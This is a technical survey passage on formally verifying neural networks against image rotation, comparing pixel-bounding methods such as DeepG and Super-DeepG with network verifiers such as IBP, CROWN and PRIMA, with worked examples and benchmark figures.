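4. For each batch of images, multiply the stored weights by the brightnesses of their source pixels, and add up the products that belong to the same output pixel.

In the second step, FGV does the same arithmetic for every pair of source and output pixels. A steering image has 13,200 pixel positions, so there are about 174 million pairs for each piece. With pieces as small as 0.001°, usually only four source pixels (0.03%) matter for each output pixel, so nearly all the results are zero. Earlier programs processed only the relevant source pixels, but their number and position vary from one output pixel to the next, which made it hard to process all the pixels in parallel. Doing the same arithmetic for every pair suits a graphics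 processor, and FGV drops the zeros before any image comes in.

Yang and colleagues compared the speed of FGV and Semantify-NN, Mohapatra and colleagues' verifier. For a batch of 128 CIFAR10 images, computing interval bounds under rotation took 22.8 seconds with Semantify-NN's program and 0.0026 seconds with FGV. Passing the bounds through the network took another 0.0043 seconds, so bounding the pixels went from almost all of the total time to a little over a third. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, since Semantify-NN's program runs on an ordinary processor. When FGV also ran on an ordinary processor, one image at a time, it was still about 200 times faster. This speed lets Yang and colleagues compute certified bounds at every step of training.

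Sharing the weights requires dividing the angle range into the same pieces for every image. A verifier could instead start with a few large pieces and split only those that give wide output ranges. This would need fewer boxes for an easy image, but the pieces would differ between images, so the verifier could no longer prepare one set of weights for a whole batch.

### Semantify-NN and its successors

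Semantify-NN, by Mohapatra and colleagues, expresses the rotation as extra layers in front of a classifier. The enlarged network has a single input, the angle, so verifiers designed for pixel noise can handle rotation without a separate program for bounding the pixels. Each pixel's interpolation weight is max(0, 1 − d), divided by the total of these values over all pixels, where d is the straight-line distance from the source point to the pixel. These weights differ from those used in bilinear interpolation.

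Each weight is zero at almost every angle and rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range. Two straight lines bound this spike very loosely, even over 2°. Mohapatra and colleagues needed to split the range of angles into about 40,000 pieces to get good results on MNIST and CIFAR10, which was too slow because the time is proportional to the number of pieces.

In implicit splitting, the verifier cuts a piece of the angle range into smaller parts and computes the range of every neuron's input for each part. It then merges these ranges and uses them to build one set of linear bounds for the whole piece. Building a separate set for each part would take much more computation. For one MNIST classifier, the average certified angle was 0.63° with no splitting and 2.5° with ten implicit parts. With pieces of 0.5°, each cut into 100 implicit parts, it rose to 46.2°. A search over a grid of angles found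 misclassifications at 51.4° on average, so the certified angle could not have been much larger. On a CIFAR10 classifier the gap was much wider, with a certified angle of 14.8° and a successful attack at 37.5°.

Implicit splitting cannot fully replace ordinary splitting, because all the parts of a piece share one set of bounds and the argument about blended images still applies. In a test on ten MNIST images, using 0.3° pieces with five implicit parts each certified rotations up to 50° on average, while using 3° pieces with fifteen parts each certified less than 1°.

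*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes Semantify-NN's bounds as often loose or uninformative. Cohen and colleagues left Semantify-NN out of their comparison because it is slower than FGV and less precise than DeepG. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced DeepG, Balunović, Baader and colleagues attribute the imprecision to bounding each operation separately, which loosens the bounds at every step. DeepG instead treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function and bounds it above and below by linear functions of the angle.

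## How can the pixel bounds be made tighter?

Linear pixel bounds replace each pixel's fixed interval with two straight lines. If p(θ) is the brightness of one pixel after a rotation by θ, the verifier looks for numbers A, B, A′ and B′ such that

Aθ + B ≤ p(θ) ≤ A′θ + B′

for every angle θ in the piece. An interval is the special case in which both slopes, A and A′, are zero.

Because the lines depend on θ, linear bounds preserve the relationship between pixels that change together. The two-pixel network described earlier outputs 10 times the difference between two pixels that both equal 0.5 + t. Interval bounds on this output were always somewhat loose, however many pieces the verifier used. With linear bounds, the upper and lower lines for both pixels are exactly 0.5 + t, so the t cancels in the subtraction and a single pass proves that the output is always 0.

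Lines rarely fit this well. If the two lines for each pixel were a distance g apart, the certified range would be [−10g, 10g]. For any network that outputs a weighted sum of the pixels, the bounds on the output at a given angle are Σ|wᵢ|gᵢ apart, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel i and gᵢ is the gap between that pixel's two lines. The same formula applies to intervals, but gᵢ is then the full range of the pixel's brightness over the piece.

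Linear bounds can be far tighter than intervals. For the pixel at the edge of a lane marking, interval arithmetic gave a range 0.387 wide for angles from 0.5° to 1°. The true brightness falls almost linearly over those angles, so two parallel lines less than 0.00004 apart enclose it. When brightness varies smoothly like this, halving the range of angles cuts the gap between the lines to a quarter, but only halves the width of an interval. The verifier benefits only if it carries the lines into the network, as linear relaxation methods do, instead of turning them back into intervals at the first layer.

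### DeepG

DeepG, the 2019 system of Balunović and colleagues, finds the lines for one pixel at a time in three steps. The steps below are for the lower line, and the upper line is found the same way.

1. **Fit a line to samples.** DeepG picks some angles at random, computes the pixel's brightness at each, and finds the line that stays at or below all these samples with the smallest average gap. This is a linear program, meaning that both the quantity to minimize and the constraints are linear, so standard software solves it exactly.
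2. **Bound how fast the error can change.** Let r(θ) = p(θ) − (Aθ + B) be the pixel's height above the line. Between samples, r may be negative, which would make the line unsound. DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that r never changes by more than L times the change in angle. It gets L by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative.
3. **Shift the line until it is sound.** If cells of width w with centres cᵢ cover the piece, the shift is

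δ = minᵢ r(cᵢ) − L · w/2.

Every angle is within w/2 of some centre, and r can fall by at most L · w/2 over that distance. So r(θ) ≥ δ everywhere, and Aθ + B + δ is a sound lower bound.

The lane-marking pixel shows why the shift is necessary. Suppose the image turns further, from 1° to 3°, and row 8 of the original image has the same brightnesses as row 9. The source point then moves off the marking onto plain road. The pixel's brightness falls steeply until the point crosses row 9 at 1.9°, then hardly changes.

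| Angle | 1.0° | 1.4° | 1.8° | 2.2° | 2.6° | 3.0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.515 | 0.361 | 0.207 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.152 |

The best lower line for these six samples passes through the ones at 1.8° and 2.2°. Its formula is 0.401 − 0.108θ, with θ in degrees. The bend lies between those two samples. At 1.9° the line is at 0.196 but the pixel is at 0.168, so the line is unsound. Before the bend, the pixel falls by 0.386 per degree and the line by 0.108, so L = 0.278 per degree. After the bend the error changes more slowly. The shift depends on the number of cells:

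| Cells | Smallest error at a centre | L · w/2 | Shift δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.0277 | 0.0278 | −0.0555 |
| 100 | −0.0268 | 0.0028 | −0.0296 |
| 1,000 | −0.0276 | 0.0003 | −0.0279 |

With 100 cells, the sound lower line, rounded down, is 0.371 − 0.108θ. The upper line joins the pixel's values at 1° and 3° and needs a shift of less than 0.001 to be sound. The two lines are 0.18 apart on average, about half the width of the narrowest possible interval, [0.152, 0.515].

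DeepG uses cells of different sizes. It starts with large ones and keeps splitting the cell where the line might be most wrong, until the remaining uncertainty is below a tolerance ε. In Balunović and colleagues' example, a handwritten digit is rotated by up to 45°, and five samples give one pixel the lower line 1.07 − 0.9φ, with φ in radians. At φ = 0 this line is above 1, the brightest possible value. The search finds a violation of 0.08, so DeepG adds the tolerance of 0.02 and lowers the line by 0.1, to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

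The bounds are sound whichever angles are sampled, but a poor choice gives a line that must be shifted further, which makes the bounds looser. Balunović and colleagues also prove that as the number of samples grows, the average gap between the pixel value and the line comes within about ε of the smallest possible for a sound line.

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with interval bounds on image classifiers, using the same pieces and roughly equal running time. For rotations of up to 30° either way, interval bounds certified 7.1% of correctly classified digits and DeepG certified 87.8%. For rotations of up to 10°, interval bounds certified 28.4% of correctly classified CIFAR10 photographs and DeepG certified 87.8%.

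They also tested whether linear bounds alone explained the gain, using a version that bounds each addition and multiplication in the transformation separately with linear functions. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, interval bounds certified no images, the step-by-step linear bounds certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from bounding the whole computation of each pixel's brightness at once.

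A further experiment varied the number of samples and the tolerance for classifiers under rotations of up to 2° combined with 5% scaling.

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average gap between lines | Images certified | Time for the pixel bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

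Going from the second row to the last halves the gap but certifies only 1.7 percentage points more images and takes 38 times as much computation. This is hardly worthwhile for a classifier, because nearly every image is already certified. For a regression network, though, tighter pixel bounds can keep tightening the output bounds. If the network is purely linear, halving every gap would halve the slack that the pixel bounds cause in the output.

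For large networks, bounding the pixels takes only a small part of the total time. For rotations of up to 2° on a CIFAR10 classifier with 312,000 neurons, computing DeepG's lines took about 25 seconds per image, while the network verifier took 528 seconds. The lines raised the share of images certified from 1.3% to 91.1%.

### Several lines on each side

One straight line fits a bent path badly. In their 2024 method, Batten and colleagues allow several lines on each side of the pixel's path:

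maxⱼ (Aⱼθ + Bⱼ) ≤ p(θ) ≤ minⱼ (A′ⱼθ + B′ⱼ).

The tests use two lines. To fit the lower lines, the method divides the piece into two parts. Each line minimizes the average gap over its own part but must stay below the samples from the whole piece. The method then shifts the lines as DeepG does. The path has no derivative at a bend, so the method takes the Lipschitz constant from the steepest slope in any pixel square that the source point crosses.

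For the lane-marking pixel, one lower line follows the steep stretch and the other follows the flat stretch. Apart from the safety margin, the two lines together stay within about 0.0002 of the pixel's brightness. Extra lines do not tighten the upper bound, because a minimum of straight lines cannot fall and then rise again. At 2°, the upper bound remains at 0.334, halfway between the brightnesses at 1° and 3°, although the pixel's brightness is 0.167. Mohapatra and colleagues found the same limit for whole images, where a single pass also covers the averages of the images in the set.

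Batten and colleagues find that two lines help most when the pixel's path has one sharp corner. When the path has many corners, the two lines become nearly parallel and help less. More lines would help in theory, but each one adds constraints for the network verifier.

They pass these bounds to VENUS, a verifier that uses mixed-integer linear programming. A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and VENUS represents this choice with a variable that is either 0 or 1. Given enough time, it can search through the combinations and determine exactly whether any image within the pixel bounds changes the classifier's answer. The pixel bounds still contain images that no rotation produces, so VENUS can fail to certify a network that is robust to rotation.

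Using two lines on each side instead of one raised the share of digits certified from 20% to 48% for one convolutional classifier, tested on 50 digits under rotations of up to 10° without splitting the angle range and with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The average time also fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because tighter bounds settled more cases early. For a small two-layer classifier and rotations of up to 5°, the share rose only from 26% to 28%, because the pixel paths are nearly straight over such a small range.

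Much of the improvement over DeepG's published results comes from VENUS rather than the extra lines. Batten and colleagues separate the two effects by also running VENUS with one line on each side. The percentages are shares of the correctly classified images.

| Classifier and transformation | DeepG's result | One line, VENUS | Two lines, VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
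| CIFAR10, rotation ±2° and shear ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

For the photographs, changing the verifier accounts for 10.8 of the 11.8 percentage points gained. Batten and colleagues suggest that the second line adds little here because the test already splits the range into small pieces.

### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, published by Cohen and colleagues in April 2026, keeps one line on each side but computes the lines much faster. It replaces the two slowest parts of DeepG with calculations that a graphics processor can do for all pixels at once.

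Super-DeepG first replaces the linear program. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise raising it slightly would reduce the average gap, so Super-DeepG tries each sample as the point of contact. To stay below the other samples, a line touching the sample at angle θₚ must have a slope no greater than the smallest slope between that sample and any sample to its right, and no less than the largest slope between that sample and any sample to its left.

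Within these limits, the average gap changes linearly with the slope, so the best slope is at one end of the allowed range. It is the largest allowed slope if θₚ is below the average sampled angle, and the smallest if θₚ is above it. (For the lower line, Cohen and colleagues' published formula swaps these two cases.) The program keeps the best line over all contact points. In the lane-marking example, the average angle is 2°, and the contact point at 1.8° gives a line with slope −0.108, the same line as before.

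With one parameter and P samples, this means computing about P² slopes per pixel, without a solver. With two parameters, such as a horizontal and a vertical shift, the lines become planes and the program tries every set of three samples. This still takes little computation because few samples are enough. For digits under rotations of up to 30°, using more than 10 samples brought no major improvement.

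The second replacement is for the step-by-step splitting of cells. Super-DeepG uses N equal cells from the start and applies the correction formula to all of them in one pass. To make the Lipschitz term no larger than DeepG's tolerance, it needs

N ≥ L × (width of the piece) / (2ε).

For digits, Cohen and colleagues use L = 29 per radian. A 1° piece with ε = 0.001 then needs about 250 cells. DeepG would skip many of these cells, but on a graphics processor, evaluating them all is faster than deciding which ones to skip.

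With equivalent settings, Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every test. The largest difference was on scaled CIFAR10 images, where Super-DeepG certified 75% and DeepG 69%. The two systems certified equal shares in the four tests below. The shares in the table are out of 100 test images, including those the classifier gets wrong without rotation.

| Classifier and transformation | Piece size | Certified by both | DeepG, time per image | Super-DeepG, time per image |
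|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| Digits, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| Digits, shift ±1 pixel, both directions | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |

The speed-up in the first row is 526 times, but some of it comes from hardware. DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and Cohen and colleagues note that their DeepG times are slower than the originally published ones. The speed-up also depends on the settings. It is 42 times in the second row, where both systems use 1,000 samples and a very small tolerance. With 10 samples in that test, Super-DeepG's time drops to 0.13 seconds and it still certifies 86%.

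Tighter pixel bounds save less time on classifiers trained for interval bounds. On one such CIFAR10 classifier, FGV certified 63.2% of images for rotations of up to 10°, using 100,000 pieces and 1.04 seconds per image. Super-DeepG certified 63.1% with only 1,600 pieces but took almost as long, at 0.97 seconds. On digits, Super-DeepG used 30 pieces to FGV's 240 but was 85 times slower. FGV can reuse its interpolation weights for every image, whereas the lines in Super-DeepG depend on the pixel brightnesses of each image.

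### More lines or more pieces?

Batten and colleagues argue for more lines because a second line needs only another small linear program, while each additional piece requires another run of the network verifier, which can be very slow. Cohen and colleagues argue for more pieces because each additional run is fast with an efficient verifier on a graphics processor. They compared the two approaches on digits rotated by up to 30°, taking the piecewise method's results from its publication because they could not run it themselves.

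| Method | Piece size | Samples | Cells | Certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise, with VENUS | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 91% | 28.3 s |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98% | 8.54 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98% | 0.40 s |

(Batten and colleagues describe their pieces as ten of 3°, but ten pieces covering a range of 60° would be 6° each, as Cohen and colleagues list them.)

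With equal pieces, the piecewise method certifies five more images out of 100, although the network verifier also differs in this comparison. With 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certifies every image that the classifier labels correctly, so tighter bounds cannot increase the number of certified images in this test.

The lane-marking pixel shows why smaller pieces are so effective. The table gives the average gap between the best possible upper and lower bounds over the range from 1° to 3°.

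| Bounds on the pixel | One piece of 2° | Two pieces of 1° |
|---|---|---|
| Exact interval | 0.364 | 0.182 |
| One line on each side | 0.167 | 0.009 |
| Two lines on each side | 0.092 | 0.008 |

Adding a second line to the single piece nearly halves the gap. Splitting the piece in two reduces it by a factor of 18, because one of the new pieces has no bend and the other has one only near its end. After the split, a second line makes little difference.

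On real images, splitting the rotation range also seems likely to tighten the bounds more than adding another line. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* measures the average area between the upper and lower bounds on each pixel's brightness, plotted against the angle. Over a 20° rotation, adding another line to the original piecewise method reduced this area by 6% for digits and 7% for CIFAR10. With the original method, the area over 20° was about 10 times the area over 5° for digits and 14 times for CIFAR10. If every 5° stretch were equally easy to bound, splitting the 20° range into four would reduce the total area by roughly 60% for digits and 70% for CIFAR10.

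In the newer version, bounding the pixels took 7.0 seconds per digit for a 5° range and 36.2 seconds for a 20° range. Splitting a 20° range into four 5° pieces might therefore take less time than bounding it whole, before counting the additional runs of the network verifier. The best choice depends mainly on how long each of those runs takes. Using more lines is better if the verifier is a mixed-integer solver that needs many minutes per run, while using more pieces is better if it is a single linear pass that takes milliseconds.

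### What carries over to regression

The certification rates above are all for classifiers, but the pixel bounds are also sound for regression networks, such as a steering network, because they depend only on the original image, the range of angles and the interpolation rule. Super-DeepG runs as an additional first layer within auto_LiRPA, an open-source verification library. To use it for regression, one would place a regression network after that layer and read the bounds on the output instead of checking which class scores highest.

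Linear bounds on steering images would probably need pieces of a few tenths of a degree or less to fit as well as 1° pieces do on digits. A pixel's path can bend whenever its source point crosses a row or column of the original image. At the edge of a digit 28 pixels wide, 14 pixels from the centre, the source point crosses a row about every 4°, so most 1° pieces contain no such bend. At the edge of a steering image 200 pixels wide, it crosses a row about every 0.6°. Even with pieces of 0.1°, the range of 2° either way would need only 40 pieces, compared with the 4,000 that FGV used.

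Nobody appears to have published a certified width or a certified MAE for a regression network under whole-image rotation using DeepG, the piecewise method or Super-DeepG, so it is unknown how much these methods would narrow the steering ranges. Certification rates for classifiers can't be used to estimate this, because a classifier that is certified with 1° pieces may still have very loose bounds on its scores.

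The closest published result is for controllers that choose an action from an image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* uses DeepG to bound simulated scenes in which separate objects move, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum. It blends the bounds for the objects into bounds on the whole image and passes them through a six-layer network to get a range of control actions. From this range it computes which positions and speeds the system can reach at the next step, and repeats the process. Bounding a 100 × 100 pixel colour image took between 4.3 and 26.2 seconds, depending on the system.

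The method produced useful ranges for several steps ahead, which shows that DeepG's lines can work with a network used as a controller. But the reported slack is the distance between the bounds on the system's state and the most extreme states found by sampling, so it combines looseness from the pixel bounds, the network and the equations of motion. The slack grows with every step, and it was larger for 100 × 100 images than for smaller ones, most clearly for the jointed pendulum. Each image size had its own controller, so the difference may arise because larger images are harder to bound or because the controller trained on them behaved more erratically.

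## Why do bounds widen inside the network?

Intervals grow as they pass through the layers, so even Yang and colleagues' very narrow pixel intervals led to a certified range of 180° for the steering network with ordinary training. Part of this growth reflects the network's real sensitivity to its input, and the rest is overestimation by the bounding method.

### Passing intervals through the layers

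The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper bound for every value through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the intervals entering a layer as a list of centres μ and a list of radii r, where a radius is half an interval's width. For a linear layer with weights W and biases b,

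new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs disappear because, in the worst case, each input moves to whichever end of its interval pushes the result in the same direction. For example, a neuron might compute 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 from inputs in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. The new centre is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4, the new radius is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the interval is [0.9, 1.9].

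A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP applies it to each end of the interval [l, u] and gets [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues found that networks can adapt to IBP during training, but on an arbitrary network its bounds are often loose.

Both rules are exact for a single neuron. The looseness comes from chaining them. A ReLU cannot make an interval wider, so only the linear layers add width, and for a network with L layers

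output radius ≤ |W_L| · … · |W₂| · |W₁| · input radius.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare this product with the exact answer for networks that have no ReLUs. There IBP gives exactly the product above, while the true radius is

|W_L · … · W₂ · W₁| · input radius.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) differs from the true product only in that it removes the signs at every layer, before positive and negative effects can cancel. Each entry of the true product adds up the effects of one input along every path through the network. If an input raises the output by 5 along one path and lowers it by 5 along another, its true effect is zero, but IBP counts an effect of 10.

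*Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025) illustrates the widening with a square that each layer rotates by 45°. IBP encloses the tilted square in an upright box, then rotates the box and encloses it again. Each layer multiplies the box's width by √2. After eight layers the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

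Bounds widen much more in larger layers. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) shows that a random rotation of n values widens IBP's intervals by a factor of about √(2n/π). With 100 neurons per layer, the factor is about 8, so five layers widen the intervals about 32,000 times. The true range grows only about 8 times, because five rotations in a row amount to a single rotation. Trained networks are not random rotations, and ReLUs block some of the paths, but their bounds widen with depth for the same reason.

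Few networks avoid this widening by chance. Mao and colleagues prove that interval bound propagation (IBP) is exact for two linear layers only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths between them have the same sign. In a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and no zero weights, the combined matrix W₂W₁ has 10,000 entries, but under this condition only 199 of their signs can be chosen independently.

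### A network with two neurons

A small network with ReLUs shows the same loss:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂, with x in [−1, 1].

The output y is the absolute value of x, so its exact range is [0, 1]. IBP bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, each by [0, 1], which gives [0, 2] for y. h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ only at x = −1, so they are never both large, but a separate interval for each neuron cannot represent this.

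Linear relaxation can. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies in [l, u] and can be negative or positive, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α is any slope from 0 to 1. In the example, h₁ ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 and h₂ ≤ −0.5x + 0.5. Adding these makes x cancel and leaves y ≤ 1. With α = 0 the lower lines give y ≥ 0, so the certified range is [0, 1], which is exact.

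### Working backwards from the output

CROWN, a method from 2018, and DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues introduced in the paper that also covers rotation, extend this idea to deep networks by working backwards. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier takes these steps:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
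3. Write the neurons' inputs in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients. Positive and negative terms cancel here.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then set each input to whichever end of its interval makes the result largest.

The verifier therefore keeps the signs until the last step. If the inputs are linear pixel bounds instead of intervals, it can go back one more step, to the rotation angle.

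The method loses precision only at unstable neurons, whose input can be either negative or positive. If the input is always positive, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it is always negative, the ReLU outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so linear bounds represent them exactly. For an unstable neuron with input in [−1, 1], the upper bounding line is 0.5 too high when the input is 0.

The lines for an unstable neuron depend on l and u, the bounds on its input, so the verifier needs these bounds for every unstable neuron before it can bound the output. To get tight bounds, it runs the backward steps from each of those neurons in turn, as if each were an output, which adds computing time.

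The lower slope α also matters. With α = 1 for h₁ and α = 0 for h₂ in the example, the lower bound would be y ≥ x, which has a minimum of −1 and is worse than IBP's 0. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes an algorithm that computes both kinds of bound at each layer and keeps the tighter one. A later version of CROWN, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the final bound.

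A verifier can also preserve dependence while working forwards. Krukowski and colleagues use affine arithmetic, which stores each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs and adds a new error variable at each unstable ReLU. In the example this gives

h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e₁

h₂ = 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. The sum is again in [0, 1]. Each new variable adds to the cost, so the method slows down as the number of unstable neurons grows.

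### Bounding neurons together

Linear relaxation is not always exact, because it encloses each ReLU separately. Suppose a network has two inputs, both in [−1, 1], and computes

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Each ReLU's input lies in [−2, 2]. In the linear relaxation, the ReLUs' upper lines add up to x₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. The true maximum is 2. Both ReLU inputs can equal 2 only if x₁ = 2, which is not allowed.

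| Method | Certified range |
|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] |
| Linear relaxation of each neuron | [0, 3] |
| Both neurons bounded together | [0, 2] |
| Branch-and-bound, four cases | [0, 2] |

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once, in this example h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. PRIMA, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, does this for many overlapping groups, usually of three neurons, and passes the inequalities to a linear-programming solver. Computing the exact inequalities for a group of four takes several minutes, but PRIMA's approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. On a five-layer digit classifier under pixel noise, DeepPoly certified about 16% of images and PRIMA 51%, but PRIMA needed up to 160 seconds per image, far longer than DeepPoly. Attacks failed on 84% of the images, so PRIMA left up to a third of all images undecided.

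Adding more inequalities cannot always remove all the slack. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that multi-neuron convex relaxations cannot be exact for every network, even if they treat any finite number of neurons and layers optimally. Splitting the inputs into smaller regions restores exactness.

### Splitting into cases

Branch-and-bound splits a problem until each part is easy to solve. It can split an unstable ReLU into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. In the example with two inputs, splitting both ReLUs gives four cases, and the network is linear in each. The largest upper bound among them is 2, which is exact. Like VENUS, this method can solve every verification problem given enough time, but k unstable neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues note in *Complete Verification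 via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that the method becomes less effective as networks grow. They combine it with multi-neuron relaxation to tighten the bounds in each case.

Branch-and-bound can also split the input region. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes a linear bound for the whole region and splits the region only if that bound is inconclusive. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. When the only input is a rotation angle, this amounts to parameter splitting focused on the difficult angles.

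α,β-CROWN answers yes-or-no questions of the form "is F(x) > 0 everywhere in this region?" For a steering network f, setting F(x) = t − f(x) asks whether the output always stays below t. Repeating the question with different values of t locates the upper end of the range. If the output lies within a span of 180°, ten answers locate each end to within 0.2°, provided that the verifier settles every question in time.

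This combination of linear relaxation and branch-and-bound is the leading approach. α,β-CROWN, which uses it, won the 2025 and 2026 editions of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that runs verifiers on shared benchmarks.

| Place | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN, 1,566.9 | α,β-CROWN, 2,344.0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT, 1,430.2 | Vibecheck, 2,278.6 |
| 3 | PyRAT, 1,228.4 | PyRAT, 1,813.6 |
| 4 | CORA, 987.2 | NeuralSAT, 1,725.5 |

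The scores come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Scores depend on the number of benchmarks, so they are not comparable between years. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

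The 2026 results also give an idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that used CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the difference is that SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered 24.

Even the winner, α,β-CROWN, can run out of time. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of it on six image classifiers under pixel noise, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It left 2,994 of 60,000 questions (5%) unanswered, including 14% of those for one network, although certified training had made all six networks easier to verify.

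None of the benchmarks tests a steering network under rotation. The closest is MetaRoom, in which a camera turns slightly from side to side and a classifier names the object in view. Each verification query covers a tiny movement, such as 0.00025° either way. Covering a 4° range would take 8,000 such queries per image.

### A steering network under pixel noise

Müller and colleagues' steering experiment shows the benefit of bounding neurons together in regression, though it concerns pixel noise, not rotation. The network, Nvidia's DAVE, has about 107,000 neurons and 27 million connections. The researchers trained it on images that an attack had altered to increase the error, and evaluated it on every twentieth test image, about 99 in all.

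PRIMA was compared with GPUPoly, which applies linear relaxation to one neuron at a time on a graphics processor. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* explains that GPUPoly also accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations and in the network's. The standard MAE was 7.37° throughout.

| Noise per pixel value | Verifier | Empirical MAE | Certified MAE | Certified width | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
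| 1/255 | GPUPoly | 9.41° | 10.35° | 5.75° | 1.55 s |
| 1/255 | PRIMA | 9.41° | 10.17° | 5.30° | 154.2 s |
| 2/255 | GPUPoly | 11.46° | 18.35° | 19.63° | 2.41 s |
| 2/255 | PRIMA | 11.46° | 17.05° | 17.03° | 239.5 s |

(These are the figures from the journal version. An earlier preprint gives PRIMA a width of 16.54° at 2/255 and a time of 130.1 seconds at 1/255.)

PRIMA closes about 19% of the gap between empirical and certified MAE at both noise levels and takes about 100 times as long. At 1/255, it lowers certified MAE by only 0.18°, which hardly matters given a standard error of 7.37°. At 2/255, it lowers certified MAE by 1.30° and width by 2.60°.

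Doubling the noise widens the certified bounds much more than changing the verifier does. The error that the attack adds to the standard MAE doubles, from 2.04° to 4.09°, but GPUPoly's certified width grows 3.4 times and PRIMA's 3.2 times. If the attack comes close to the true worst case, most of the extra width is slack. The slack probably grows because wider intervals make more neurons unstable and widen the gap between the upper and lower bounding lines at each one.

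### How many pieces does a rotation need?

Pixel noise has too many dimensions to split finely, but rotation has only one. The product bound shows what splitting achieves with IBP. Let G be the sum of the output's row in |W_L| · … · |W₁|, which is the most that IBP can magnify a width shared by all the pixels. With K equal pieces, the widest pixel interval is about c/K, where c depends on the image and the range of angles. Each piece then gives an output range at most Gc/K wide. That range contains at least one true output, so it can extend past the exact range by no more than its own width. Counting both ends,

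slack ≤ 2Gc/K.

Doubling the number of pieces halves this limit, as with the two-pixel network. The verifier needs 2Gc/s pieces to guarantee a slack of at most s, and G can grow exponentially with depth.

In Yang and colleagues' steering experiment, 4,000 pieces gave pixel intervals at most 0.0040 wide, so c is about 16. With that many pieces, the slack is guaranteed to be at most 1° only if G is at most 125° per unit of brightness. If G were 32,000, like the magnification in the five random layers, the same guarantee would require about a million pieces. Their verifier took 28 microseconds per piece, so one image would take 29 seconds, or almost four minutes with one more such layer.

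The actual slack is usually below the limit because inactive ReLUs block many paths. But IBP's rate of improvement does not increase as the pieces shrink. Once the pieces are so small that no ReLU switches on or off within one, the output width for a piece is exactly the product of the absolute weights along the active paths, multiplied by the pixel widths, so halving the piece only halves the output width.

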